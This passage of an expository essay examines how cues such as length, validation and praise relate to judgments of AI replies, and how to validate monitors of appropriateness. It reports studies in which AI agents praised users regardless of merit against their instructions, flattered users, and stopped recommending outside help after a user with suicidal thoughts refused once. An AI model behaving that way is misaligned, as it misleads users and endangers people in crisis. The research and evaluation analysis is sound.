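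People can also judge a conversation without hearing the words. Raman, Raj Prabhu and Hung (2022), in *Perceived Conversation Quality in Spontaneous Interactions*, had raters watch overhead video of people mingling, without intelligible speech. The raters tended to score groups higher when they were smaller, when members spoke about equally and seldom interrupted, and when members spent time moving in coordination. A transcript can show who spoke and how much, but it leaves out how people moved, which matters for a robot like the one in the care home. In a text chat, the transcript contains the assistant's whole side of the conversation but still omits physical reactions from the user, such as a sigh.

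### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A trained classifier reproduces the habits of the people who labeled its examples. If raters take an expression from African American English as an insult, the classifier learns to give it a high toxicity weight and flags it even when friends use it affectionately. This is a plausible explanation for the evidence, mentioned earlier, that automated systems flag posts in that dialect more often than other posts.

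A language model that follows written instructions does not need those labels, but its training text has its own biases. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, since superseded, coded messages from different groups equally well. GPT-4o and two trained people sorted each of 8,479 chat messages into one of five categories, such as sharing information or acknowledging a partner. The messages came from online teams of four working on a negotiation, a group decision or a puzzle. The table shows agreement, measured by kappa, with one of the two people serving as the expert.

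| Participants | All tasks: two people | All tasks: GPT-4o and expert | Negotiation: two people | Negotiation: GPT-4o and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.653 | 0.678 | 0.488 | 0.605 |
| Black | 0.652 | 0.613 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| Hispanic | 0.667 | 0.685 | 0.405 | 0.572 |
| Asian | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.634 | 0.476 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was generally consistent across groups. Their results support this for gender, but less strongly for ethnicity. On messages from Asian participants, GPT-4o agreed with the expert significantly less than the second person did, both overall and in the negotiation. The team attributes the negotiation result to the small sample. That could be right, since there were only 176 such messages and the team made many comparisons, but a small sample is also a reason not to conclude that the groups are equal.

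The team also argues that the gap between Black and white participants in the negotiation arose because GPT-4o did unusually well on white participants' messages, not because it did badly on Black participants'. The figures support this, but the explanation would do little to reassure the people being assessed, because replacing the second human coder with GPT-4o would have made the coding less even across the two groups. The difference in kappa between the groups was 0.02 when the two human coders were compared and 0.17 when GPT-4o was compared with the expert.

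Agreement with an expert can't reveal a bias that the expert shares. If the expert and the model misread a dialect in the same way, kappa will be high. Also, the categories in this study concerned teamwork, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would mistake friendly teasing for abuse.

A model can produce similar results across groups and still be inaccurate. In the clinical study, LLaMA's rate of "yes" answers differed substantially between white and non-white patients for six of the 20 signals, while two smaller models showed no such disparities. But the smaller models' balanced accuracy was close to 0.5, the level expected from random guessing, which would also produce similar rates for both groups. Equal rates might not even have been correct, since the human coders rated doctors as warmer than average in 53 percent of excerpts with white patients and 34 percent of those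 with non-white patients. Only 17 of the 91 patients were non-white, so all these comparisons are uncertain.

### Is a language model's judgment a low-level cue?

A low-level cue is one that takes little interpretation to identify. A language model's rating may not qualify, even though it is a number and a program can obtain it almost as easily as a word count, because the amount of interpretation depends on the question. Whether a reply contains a question is a low-level cue, no matter who or what checks, while whether the reply is appropriate is a global judgment. Whether it gives advice that nobody requested falls in between, because the answer takes some understanding of the conversation but concerns a particular passage that anyone can look up.

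A language model's main advantage is that it can use context. Given the setting, the roles and the earlier turns, it can judge "How may I help you?" appropriate after Alex drops his pills and inappropriate after he says hello. The measured gains are modest so far. On the Reddit conversations, the best language model beat the best older classifier by about two percentage points, although forecasting may not show this advantage well because the outcome also depends on what people decide to do later.

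The main drawback of using a language model is that its ratings are less transparent. Anyone who doubts a Respect score from the police study can list the features in the remark, look up their weights and redo the sum. Nobody can check a language model's rating this way. The model can generate an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what produced the rating.

Ratings also depend on the prompt. LLaMA's balanced accuracy in rating patients' nervousness was 0.51 with instructions alone and 0.73 with a few examples, though only about 13 excerpts contained any nervousness. Hao's team adds that results can vary between runs even when the model always picks its most probable next word.

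Some methods let people inspect part of the process. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), a study of discussions on the software site GitHub, had a language model summarize how a conversation was developing and then use the summary to forecast whether the conversation would turn toxic. A moderator who doubts the forecast can compare the summary with the conversation. Similarly, a developer could have a model quote every piece of unrequested advice in an assistant's replies and then count the quotations. A reviewer could dispute each quotation, like an item in a human coder's tally, but would have to read the full conversations to find advice the model missed.

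## Whether the cues keep their meaning when the speaker is an AI

Most of the research on cues examines how people such as teachers, counselors, doctors, police officers and Wikipedia editors talk to other people. A developer who uses this research to build a monitor assumes that the same cues will predict the same judgments when a language model produces the words. There is a good argument against this assumption and a fairly good reply, and studies of AI conversation support parts of both.

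### The argument against transfer

The argument's first premise is that a cue is informative in people because effort, habit or feeling usually produces it. Suppose Alex's son misses another visit, and a neighbor writes Alex a two-page letter. Alex can reasonably conclude that the neighbor cares, because an indifferent neighbor would seldom spend an evening on it. If 60 percent of caring neighbors would write such a letter but only 10 percent of indifferent ones would, the letter makes the odds that the neighbor cares six times higher.

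The second premise is that a language model produces the same cue because training favored it. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, collected phrases such as "Glad you enjoyed it!" and "I completely understand" from ChatGPT's replies. The model learned from text in which people wrote sentences like these, and raters may well have preferred replies that contained them. Length has a similar problem. A model can write a two-page reply in seconds, so it could send one to everybody. If it does so whether or not the rest of its conduct is considerate, the length of a reply is no evidence that the rest is considerate.

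A developer therefore has to establish separately that a correlation found in people also holds for models. Cues may still be informative in models for other reasons. For example, an assistant that apologizes five times in one conversation has probably made several mistakes.

The argument is also stronger for some cues than for others. A long letter matters to Alex mainly as a sign of concern, and a model can write one without being concerned. But unrequested advice is a fault in itself, so it is probably as tiresome from a robot as from a neighbor.

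One reply to this argument comes from the lens model, in which a cue is linked both to the truth about the speaker and to observers' judgments. The argument concerns only the first link. When the community's judgment is the standard, as it is for appropriateness, a monitor needs the second. Someone reading a transcript sees only the words and may judge them the same way whoever produced them. Word count could then predict complaints about a robot as well as it predicts complaints about a talkative person, even though nobody's feelings can be inferred from it.

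### Labeling a reply as AI

Researchers can test whether the supposed author affects how people judge a message by keeping the words the same and changing who is said to have written them. According to the Hebrew University's announcement (2025), *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with over 6,000 participants. They rated AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a person had written them. They also found supposedly human replies less empathic when they suspected, without being prompted, that an AI had helped.

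A later study found a much smaller penalty. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4, an older model. In the first of two experiments, 641 participants each rated five of them. Some participants believed that people had written all the texts, some believed that an AI had, and some had no information about who wrote them. The table shows the average ratings of overall quality, out of 5.

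| Actual author | Labeled human | No label | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Scores differed by about 0.45 points on average depending on who actually wrote the advice, and by about 0.17 depending on whether it was labeled as human or AI. GPT-4's advice labeled as AI scored higher than human advice labeled as human. The label's effect did not reach the team's strict threshold for significance, and they conclude from both experiments that people respond mainly to the language.

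This supports the reply, but the texts were unusual. Festor and colleagues chose texts that earlier readers had found most human, and GPT-4 wrote its texts under instructions to sound human. The participants also judged advice meant for somebody else, while those in Rubin's experiments described an emotional experience of their own and waited for an answer. Who wrote the response plausibly matters more to the person who wants comfort than to an onlooker, but neither study tested this directly.

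For a monitor, the size of the penalty matters less than whether it applies equally to all replies, because a uniform penalty leaves the correlations between cues and ratings unchanged. But Rubin's team found that the penalty came mainly from replies emphasizing shared feeling and care. Suppose that when readers think a person is writing, they give replies containing "I feel your pain" an average rating of 4.2 and other replies 3.8. When they think an AI is writing, the averages are 3.4 and 3.6. A developer who calibrated the cue on human replies would then reward an AI for using the phrase, even though readers rate AI replies lower when they contain it.

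Hiding the author from raters, as Ramnauth's team did in the small-talk study, prevents them from marking a reply down merely because a machine wrote it. But people who use an assistant usually know it is a machine, and they judge it with that knowledge. A developer who wants to predict their judgments should tell raters that a machine wrote the replies, or collect ratings with and without that information and compare them.

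### When nearly every reply contains the cue

Even if readers applied the same standard to people and models, a cue could stop being useful because models use it all the time. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by people with a background in psychology and by three language models, all now superseded, to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers gave the models' replies average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20 and the human replies 3.71. They also rated the models' replies as more appropriate.

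Length does not explain the models' advantage. One model's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the human replies, and the other two models' replies were considerably shorter.

Human annotators then marked where each reply used any of ten "tactics", such as validating the person's feelings, paraphrasing what they said, giving advice or disclosing a similar experience. The models paraphrased in 97 to 100 percent of their replies and validated in 90 to 96 percent. They also tended to use the tactics in the same order, first paraphrasing and validating, then giving advice and information. A template for this opening sequence matched 88 to 92 percent of the models' replies and 61 percent of the human ones.

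Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models do well because they have learned a template that people like. That is plausible, but the models and the human writers presumably differed in many other ways, and comparing their average ratings can't show which difference readers responded to.

The uniformity also lowers the correlation between a cue and ratings, even when the cue's effect stays the same. Suppose validation raises a reply's rating by one standard deviation, no matter who the writer is. If half of the replies contain validation, it will correlate with ratings at about 0.45. In a second study with newer models, GPT-4o validated in 96 percent of its replies. At that rate, the same effect produces a correlation of only about 0.19, because there are so few replies without validation to compare. If every reply contained validation, the correlation could not be calculated.

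A weaker correlation among AI replies therefore doesn't prove that people judge AI differently. A researcher could test this by deleting the validating sentences from a random half of a model's replies and measuring how much the ratings fall.

Some cues change their meaning for a more basic reason, which is that a model can't use them truthfully. In the first study, 17 percent of the human replies disclosed a similar experience, and none of the models' replies did. In the second, where the human replies were popular Reddit comments, 68 percent of them did. "I've had that happen to me before too" may be the most comforting line in a stranger's comment, but it would be false coming from a model, so a monitor that rewarded self-disclosure because it works for people would be rewarding deception.

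### Length, formatting and tone in votes

Much larger samples come from websites where people compare chatbots. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts its chance of winning from the difference:

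P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for differences in length and in the use of headers, lists and bold type. It measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If these are per standard deviation, as is usual for such comparisons, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56 percent of votes between equally strong models, and an answer with one standard deviation more bold type would win about 50.5 percent.

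The correction changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

A cue's coefficient can also partly reflect the effect of another cue. When the analysis left out length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Much of the apparent appeal of lists probably came from the length of the answers that contained them. Length may itself be a proxy for something else. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational, and that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

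*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the cues. Length remained by far the strongest cue, with a coefficient of 0.238, and emoji made almost no difference. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, and mildly negative ones 65 percent. Chen and colleagues think very negative answers did well because of prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult. The language model that classified tone was instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it gave requested and unprovoked insults the same label.

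These preferences seem fairly stable. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found little change in the style coefficients in votes up to July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that also corrects for length and formatting, and for how long an answer takes to load. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. It found that these voters also favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had produced the earlier turns, and it now corrects for both biases.

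Simple cues are related to lay votes on AI replies, but a cue may not mean the same thing in every setting. Longer answers tend to win on Arena, where a quarter of recent prompts were about coding. In the small-talk study, the volunteers' most common complaints included too much advice and detail. The speakers were language models in both cases, so a developer can't safely transfer a cue even from one AI setting to another. Votes also measure preference, and people often prefer flattery, so a cue that correlates with votes may not correlate with appropriateness.

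### Coding what AI systems do

Three recent studies used language models to do most of the behavioral coding of AI systems' turns. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) coded 17,930 turns from a four-day program in which young adults discussed their careers with GPT-4o. An earlier analysis of the same trial had found that, in the larger of its two studies, these participants ended up slightly less committed to their plans and more doubtful than those who answered similar questions in a written survey.

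*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) coded 452 spoken conversations in which GPT-4o discussed whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. In some, GPT-4o had instructions to defend one side. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 current chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten suggestions to seek outside help, and then changed the subject.

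| Study | People who checked the codes | Agreement (kappa) | What the team compared the codes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career program | Two coders, 200 turns | 0.34 to 0.90 between the coders for the agent's behaviors | Participants' mood, commitment and doubt |
| Discussion of feminism | Two coders, 19 conversations | For sycophancy, 0.64 between the software and one coder, 0 with the other | Change of opinion and users' impressions |
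| Declined referrals | One rater, 100 replies | 0.68 to 0.88 between the software and the rater | Other codes from the same conversations |

None of the three teams asked anyone whether the replies were appropriate. Their studies are good evidence of what the systems did, but they can't show how the cues correlate with judgments of appropriateness, and a monitor depends on that correlation.

The agreement figures also need careful reading, especially for codes that are almost always or almost never present, because a single label can then change kappa greatly. Frantzi and colleagues had their software label a conversation as sycophantic if the AI flattered the user or softened its objections so much that the user's position went unchallenged. One human coder found sycophancy in 18 of the 19 test conversations and the software in 17. They disagreed about only one conversation, and kappa was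 0.64, which counts as "substantial" agreement. The second coder found sycophancy in all 19, one more than the first, and kappa fell to zero.

In the career study, the coders agreed least on the code "challenge", which meant raising a doubt that the participant had not raised. Kappa was 0.34, although the coders agreed on 93 of 100 turns. These figures imply that both coders saw a challenge in about two turns, and only one of them did in the seven turns where they disagreed. The software agreed with people much better, at 0.85, but the team tested it only on turns where both coders had given the same answer, which are likely to be the easy ones.

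Nepal and colleagues compared the career agent's behavior with its written instructions. The agent largely followed the easily counted ones, keeping 72 percent of its replies within a two-sentence limit. It did much worse on instructions about manner. Despite a warning against automatic validation, it praised or reassured participants in 51.7 percent of its turns, or about a third excluding brief openers like "Great". The rate was between 48 and 57 percent whether participants were exploring options, describing a bad day, changing a plan or typing a few words, but it rose to 67 percent after they committed to something.

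This is direct evidence for the second premise of the argument against transfer. Praise from a mentor is informative if she gives it only for good ideas. The agent's praise depended little on what the participant had just said, so it was a poor guide to whether a plan was good.

It also had no detectable effect on the participants. Those who received more praise reported more doubt about their careers, but they had been more doubtful to begin with, and the link disappeared once the team adjusted for this. In the conversations about feminism, sycophancy was also unrelated to how much people changed their minds, but it was strongly related to how they felt about the conversation. On scales from 0 to 10, users of a sycophantic AI rated its arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs and their feelings afterwards 1.90 points more positive. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not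 sycophantic, so these estimates depend on a small group. Still, they suggest that a cue can predict users' impressions of a conversation without predicting its effect on them.

### When every turn passes and the conversation fails

In the career study, the behavior that was associated with a worse outcome is hard to see in any single turn. In one exchange, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying widely for jobs would work better. The participant wanted to do both. The agent agreed that this made sense, then asked which one felt like the right next step. Both of the agent's turns are polite, relevant and supportive, but the second question may be a problem because the participant had already answered it.

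Participants declined to choose in about 15 percent of their answers to such questions, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but participants worded these commitments less certainly than other commitments. The more often the agent asked participants to decide, the more doubt they reported at the end of the program (standardized coefficient of 0.25, adjusted for initial doubt).

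This was the only one of 32 associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it was weaker and not significant in the trial's smaller study. The pressure may not have caused the doubt, since people who were already indecisive gave the agent more reasons to ask again. But if it did, a monitor that scored each turn separately would have rated every question the agent asked as acceptable.

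A conversation can also fail because something never happens. The agent's instructions asked for gently challenging questions, but it challenged participants in only 1.2 percent of its turns. No single turn is wrong for lacking a challenge, since most turns shouldn't contain one, but 55 percent of participants finished all four sessions without receiving any. That share is close to what chance would produce. Participants received about 57 turns each on average, and at a rate of 1.2 percent, the probability of 57 turns without a challenge is about one half. The low rate for everyone was therefore a more serious fault than the uneven treatment that Nepal and colleagues see in this result.

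The study of declined referrals shows the same problem with higher stakes. The 17 chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7 percent of conversations, so all of them would pass a test of that reply alone. They differed in how long they kept recommending help after it was refused. Out of a possible ten refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94.

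In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers after the user mentioned thoughts of suicide. The user preferred to keep talking to the chatbot, and it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety, but it no longer suggested any other help. Taken alone, the reply is warm and attentive, and a monitor that measured warmth would score it highly. A reader needs the previous turns to see that the chatbot stopped recommending other help after a single refusal. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80).

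Persistence is not a good measure of conduct either. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation almost every time, but after the change of subject it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies. Of all the replies that urged users to seek help, 2 percent asked what was stopping them. Nepal, Heo and their colleagues think giving up after one refusal is hard to justify, but they leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. Clinicians and the people concerned would need to answer that before anyone could say how many referrals are right.

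Simple cues could still detect some of these faults. A program could count how often an assistant repeats a request after the user has declined it, or how many turns have passed since it last mentioned outside help. These counts require a record of the conversation but little interpretation. To validate them, researchers would need judgments of whole conversations, which votes seldom provide. Only about 18 percent of the prompts in LMArena's 2025 data came from conversations with more than one turn.

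Adding up scores for single turns can reward the worse system. Arena also ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, and one of its scores used to measure only whether an agent fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Agents that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit than those that got everything right the first time, which earned none. Since September 2026, the score has covered every turn that can be judged, and repeated corrections lower it more than a single correction that the agent acts on immediately.

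## How to test whether a monitor measures appropriateness

A monitor may count words, apologies and questions without error, and its developer may still be wrong to call the result an appropriateness score. Similarly, Arena's original score for AI agents could be an accurate count of corrected mistakes and still be a poor measure of how well an agent worked.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test that someone interprets as a measure of a quality with no fully adequate criterion. It calls this process construct validation. Appropriateness is such a quality, since users, experts and bystanders can all misjudge it in their own ways, so a monitor that is meant to measure it needs construct validation.

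One of their examples is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test is only meant to predict sweating, the correlation is enough. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety is making a further claim, and the correlation has other possible explanations. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail.

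The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career plans. Cronbach and Meehl call such a web of expected relations a nomological network. A successful prediction supports the interpretation, but a failed one is ambiguous because the test, the theory or the experiment could be at fault.

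A developer can write down similar predictions for a monitor. The score should drop when the care-home robot answers Alex's small talk with a forecast. It should stay about the same when someone rewords a good reply without changing how well it suits the conversation.

### Traits and methods

Two scores can correlate because they measure the same quality or because they were produced by the same method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed separating these causes by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

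In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. Children's ratings of courtesy correlated with their ratings of the other three traits at 0.63 to 0.76, so they seem to have rated classmates largely on a general impression. The association test's reliability for courtesy was also only 0.28, so by Spearman's formula the two measures could have correlated at no more than about 0.48 even if both had measured courtesy.

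The matrix below is an invented example. A developer tests a "tone" score that is supposed to measure appropriateness on 400 replies from a helpline assistant. Software computes the tone score and word count of each reply, and people rate how appropriate and how long it is. The diagonal entries are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

| | Tone score | Word count | Rated appropriateness | Rated length |
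|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone score (software) | 0.90 | | | |
| Word count (software) | 0.60 | 0.99 | | |
| Appropriateness (raters) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | |
| Length (raters) | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Two measures of the same trait should correlate clearly above zero. They should correlate more strongly than measures that differ in both trait and method. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. Finally, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same under every method. A developer can check this last requirement only with three or more traits.

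The tone score meets only the first requirement. Its correlation with rated appropriateness is 0.25, which is well above chance for 400 replies and might look like a modest success if reported alone. But the score correlates more strongly with people's ratings of length (0.55) and with word count (0.60). Word count also correlates with rated appropriateness slightly better than the tone score does. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises the 0.25 only to 0.31, so unreliability doesn't explain the result.

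So the tone score mostly measures reply length. One likely reason is that the program adds up pleasant words, and long replies contain more of them. The developer could divide the total by the number of words, but would then have to test the new score on new replies. Cronbach and Meehl require new data after any change in scoring.

Statisticians have since built formal models of such matrices. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a proposal for updating the framework, the models often fail to produce a stable solution, and researchers disagree about how to specify them. A matrix this small can be interpreted by reading the table, without a formal model.

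### Coverage of the concept

Before collecting data, a developer can check whether the monitor covers what people mean by appropriateness. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates four things that developers often treat as one: the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements.

Their example is text that demeans social groups. A team might define it by patterns such as comparing a group to animals or a disease, then train people to count those patterns. A colleague might point out that the list leaves out common slurs. More careful counting won't fix that, because the fault is in the definition.

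For the care-home robot, a definition might include returning a friendly remark, noticing distress, keeping replies short and not giving unrequested advice. The toy monitor, with its word limit and two banned words, checks for brevity and catches a little of the unrequested advice. Writing the definition separately also lets people who can't read code take part. Alex could say that being brushed off bothers him more than a long answer does, and the developer would learn that the monitor has no rule against brushing him off.

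### Agreement with independent judges

Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between two very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between two very different methods as evidence of validity. So if a second word list gives the same scores as the first, the developer learns little about whether either measures appropriateness.

A second language model may not be independent enough either. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models from seven providers gave the same transcripts. The scores agreed most on sentiment and innovation, and least on integrity and how specific the language was. A developer therefore can't assume that if models' scores agree on sentiment, they will also agree on conduct. Scores that do agree may reflect a bias the models share.

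Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, which applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to language models playing a persona. Each model described its persona's traits on a questionnaire, chose what the persona would do in 30 situations, and wrote free answers that another model judged. In 63 to 75 percent of the tests, depending on the dataset, different measures of the same trait agreed more than measures of different traits did. Respectfulness was among the strongest of the six traits. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't separate the persona's traits from the model's style, since the same model produced all three sets of answers.

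Asking an assistant to assess its own conduct does not solve this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behavior and found a gap between the two.

At some point, people have to judge the replies without seeing the monitor's score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale for responses to teenagers in distress. Its AI evaluator gave the same label as an expert on 77 percent of 30 items (95 percent confidence interval roughly 59 to 88 percent). Most of the disagreements arose when the expert inferred a meaning that the words did not state. Such cases matter a great deal for appropriateness, so a developer should include plenty of them in the test and report their results separately.

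### Separation from length and fluency

The matrix can show that a score is related to length, but an experiment is better at showing why. A developer could write padded versions of 100 replies, then write versions with clumsier or smoother grammar, without changing what the replies offer the user. If padding raises the score but not the ratings, the monitor is rewarding length. Cronbach and Meehl recommend this kind of intervention and mention studies in which people's test scores changed when they were told to make themselves look good to an employer.

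The opposite experiment uses minimal pairs, such as the two replies to the grieving daughter. The replies in each pair match in length and fluency but differ in appropriateness, so the monitor should give them different scores.

A score can also fail by overlapping with some broader ability. A social intelligence test used in the 1930s had parts on remembering faces, sense of humor and recognizing mental states. Campbell and Fiske point out that these parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different methods. The data were therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

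Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a similar failure in AI. Researchers have used factor analysis to extract a few underlying "capabilities" from many benchmark results, but the main factor is often a proxy for model size. Kearns included size in the statistical model, and the resulting estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method did. A developer could likewise include word count in the analysis to see what the tone score adds after accounting for length.

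An appropriateness score should still correlate somewhat with length, because an overlong reply in small talk is inappropriate partly because it is long. Some qualities also overlap in people. In one of Campbell and Fiske's datasets, people's ratings of their own assertiveness correlated more strongly with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (0.43). A developer needs to show that the score is more closely related to appropriateness than to length. Even then, the score might be measuring some other trait that wasn't tested, since no study can test them all.

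### Added prediction beyond length

Counting words costs almost nothing, so a more complicated monitor should predict ratings better than a word count does. In the invented matrix, word count alone accounts for 9 percent of the variance in rated appropriateness (0.30 squared). With two predictors, the share is

(0.30² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.098

Adding the tone score therefore raises the share from 9.0 to 9.8 percent. If the tone score had the same correlation of 0.25 with the ratings but none with length, the share would rise to 15.3 percent. A cue's correlation with the ratings is thus a poor guide to whether the cue is worth adding.

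This comparison has to use replies that were not used to build the formula. It should also allow for medium-length replies being best. Otherwise the tone score might get credit for a curved effect of length that a straight-line formula missed.

### Equal meaning across groups and media

A score of 0.7 should indicate the same level of appropriateness for every user. To check this, a developer needs ratings from each group that will use the system, including people from different cultures, speakers of different dialects, and both autistic and non-autistic users. The developer then plots ratings against scores separately for each group. If the lines have different slopes, the cue matters more to one group than to another. If they are parallel but one is higher, the same threshold is too strict for one group or too lenient for another.

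Suppose a service's autistic users rate short, literal answers 4 out of 5 on average, while its non-autistic users rate them 3. A monitor trained on the non-autistic users' ratings would penalize replies that the autistic users like. Changing the threshold for everyone would only move the error from one group to the other.

A cue can correlate well with ratings overall but negatively for some users. If the correlation is 0.60 among 90 percent of users and −0.20 among the other 10 percent, and the groups are otherwise alike, the overall correlation is 0.52. A developer who looked only at that figure would deploy a monitor that points in the wrong direction for one user in ten.

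An assistant may really treat one group worse, so a difference in average scores between groups doesn't prove that the monitor is biased. The developer has to compare the scores with what members of that group think of the same replies.

A length limit tested in text could be far too generous for a robot that speaks. A reader can skim a 40-word reply in a few seconds, but someone listening to it at 150 words a minute has to wait 16 seconds. Wallach and colleagues conclude that researchers need to re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. Sometimes the definition of what it measures won't transfer either. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one person who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince the second person that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

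### Consequences of use and the base rate

A monitor can do well on all these tests and still raise mostly false alarms, as forecasts of hostility would, because inappropriate replies are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of an assistant's turns are inappropriate. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning that it flags 80 percent of the inappropriate turns, and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning that it leaves 90 percent of the appropriate ones alone. In 10,000 turns, the results would be:

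| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Appropriate | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged turns, about 14 percent, are inappropriate. If the developer had tested the monitor on equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate turns, 89 percent of the flags would have been correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

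Specificity would have to rise to about 98.4 percent for half the flags to be correct. False alarms also add up within a conversation. If they occur independently, 20 appropriate turns have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one flag.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The monitor judges 89.8 percent of turns correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent.

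The monitor's usefulness depends on what happens after it flags a turn. A person looking for bad replies would find one in every seven flagged turns, compared with one in every 50 turns chosen at random, and so would have much less to read. But if the assistant rewrites every flagged reply, it will rewrite 980 good replies along with 160 bad ones. Passing the flagged turns to a second monitor with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags to 57 percent, but only if the two monitors made their mistakes independently, which they would not do if both misread irony.

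Yu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to safety tests. In one benchmark, the older model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of requests involving self-harm and 4.9 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. Requests involving hate or toxicity were also nearly three times as common in a large collection of real chats, so failures to refuse them should occur about six times as often as failures to refuse self-harm requests.

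### What reviews of AI evaluation have counted

Researchers have applied measurement theory to AI for some years. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that Jacobs and Wallach showed in 2021 that measures of fairness routinely capture something other than fairness. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for judging a measure, ranging from whether it looks reasonable to what happens when people use it. Wallach and colleagues adopt this list for generative AI.

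The largest count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, though 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting papers that merely argued that their tasks were realistic. Just 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell a real difference from noise.

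Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks that the designers had specified in advance, 79 percent relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68 percent used isolated turns. A single-turn test would miss a chatbot that stops recommending help after one refusal.

Both sets of counts depend on judgment. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers read the same papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged a moderate 0.52, and Yu's team describes its figures as indicative. The gaps are large enough that the general conclusion probably holds. Concern about these gaps is also widespread. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that about three-quarters of the papers it reviewed, in AI ethics and AI safety alike, raised the question of what evidence safety claims need.

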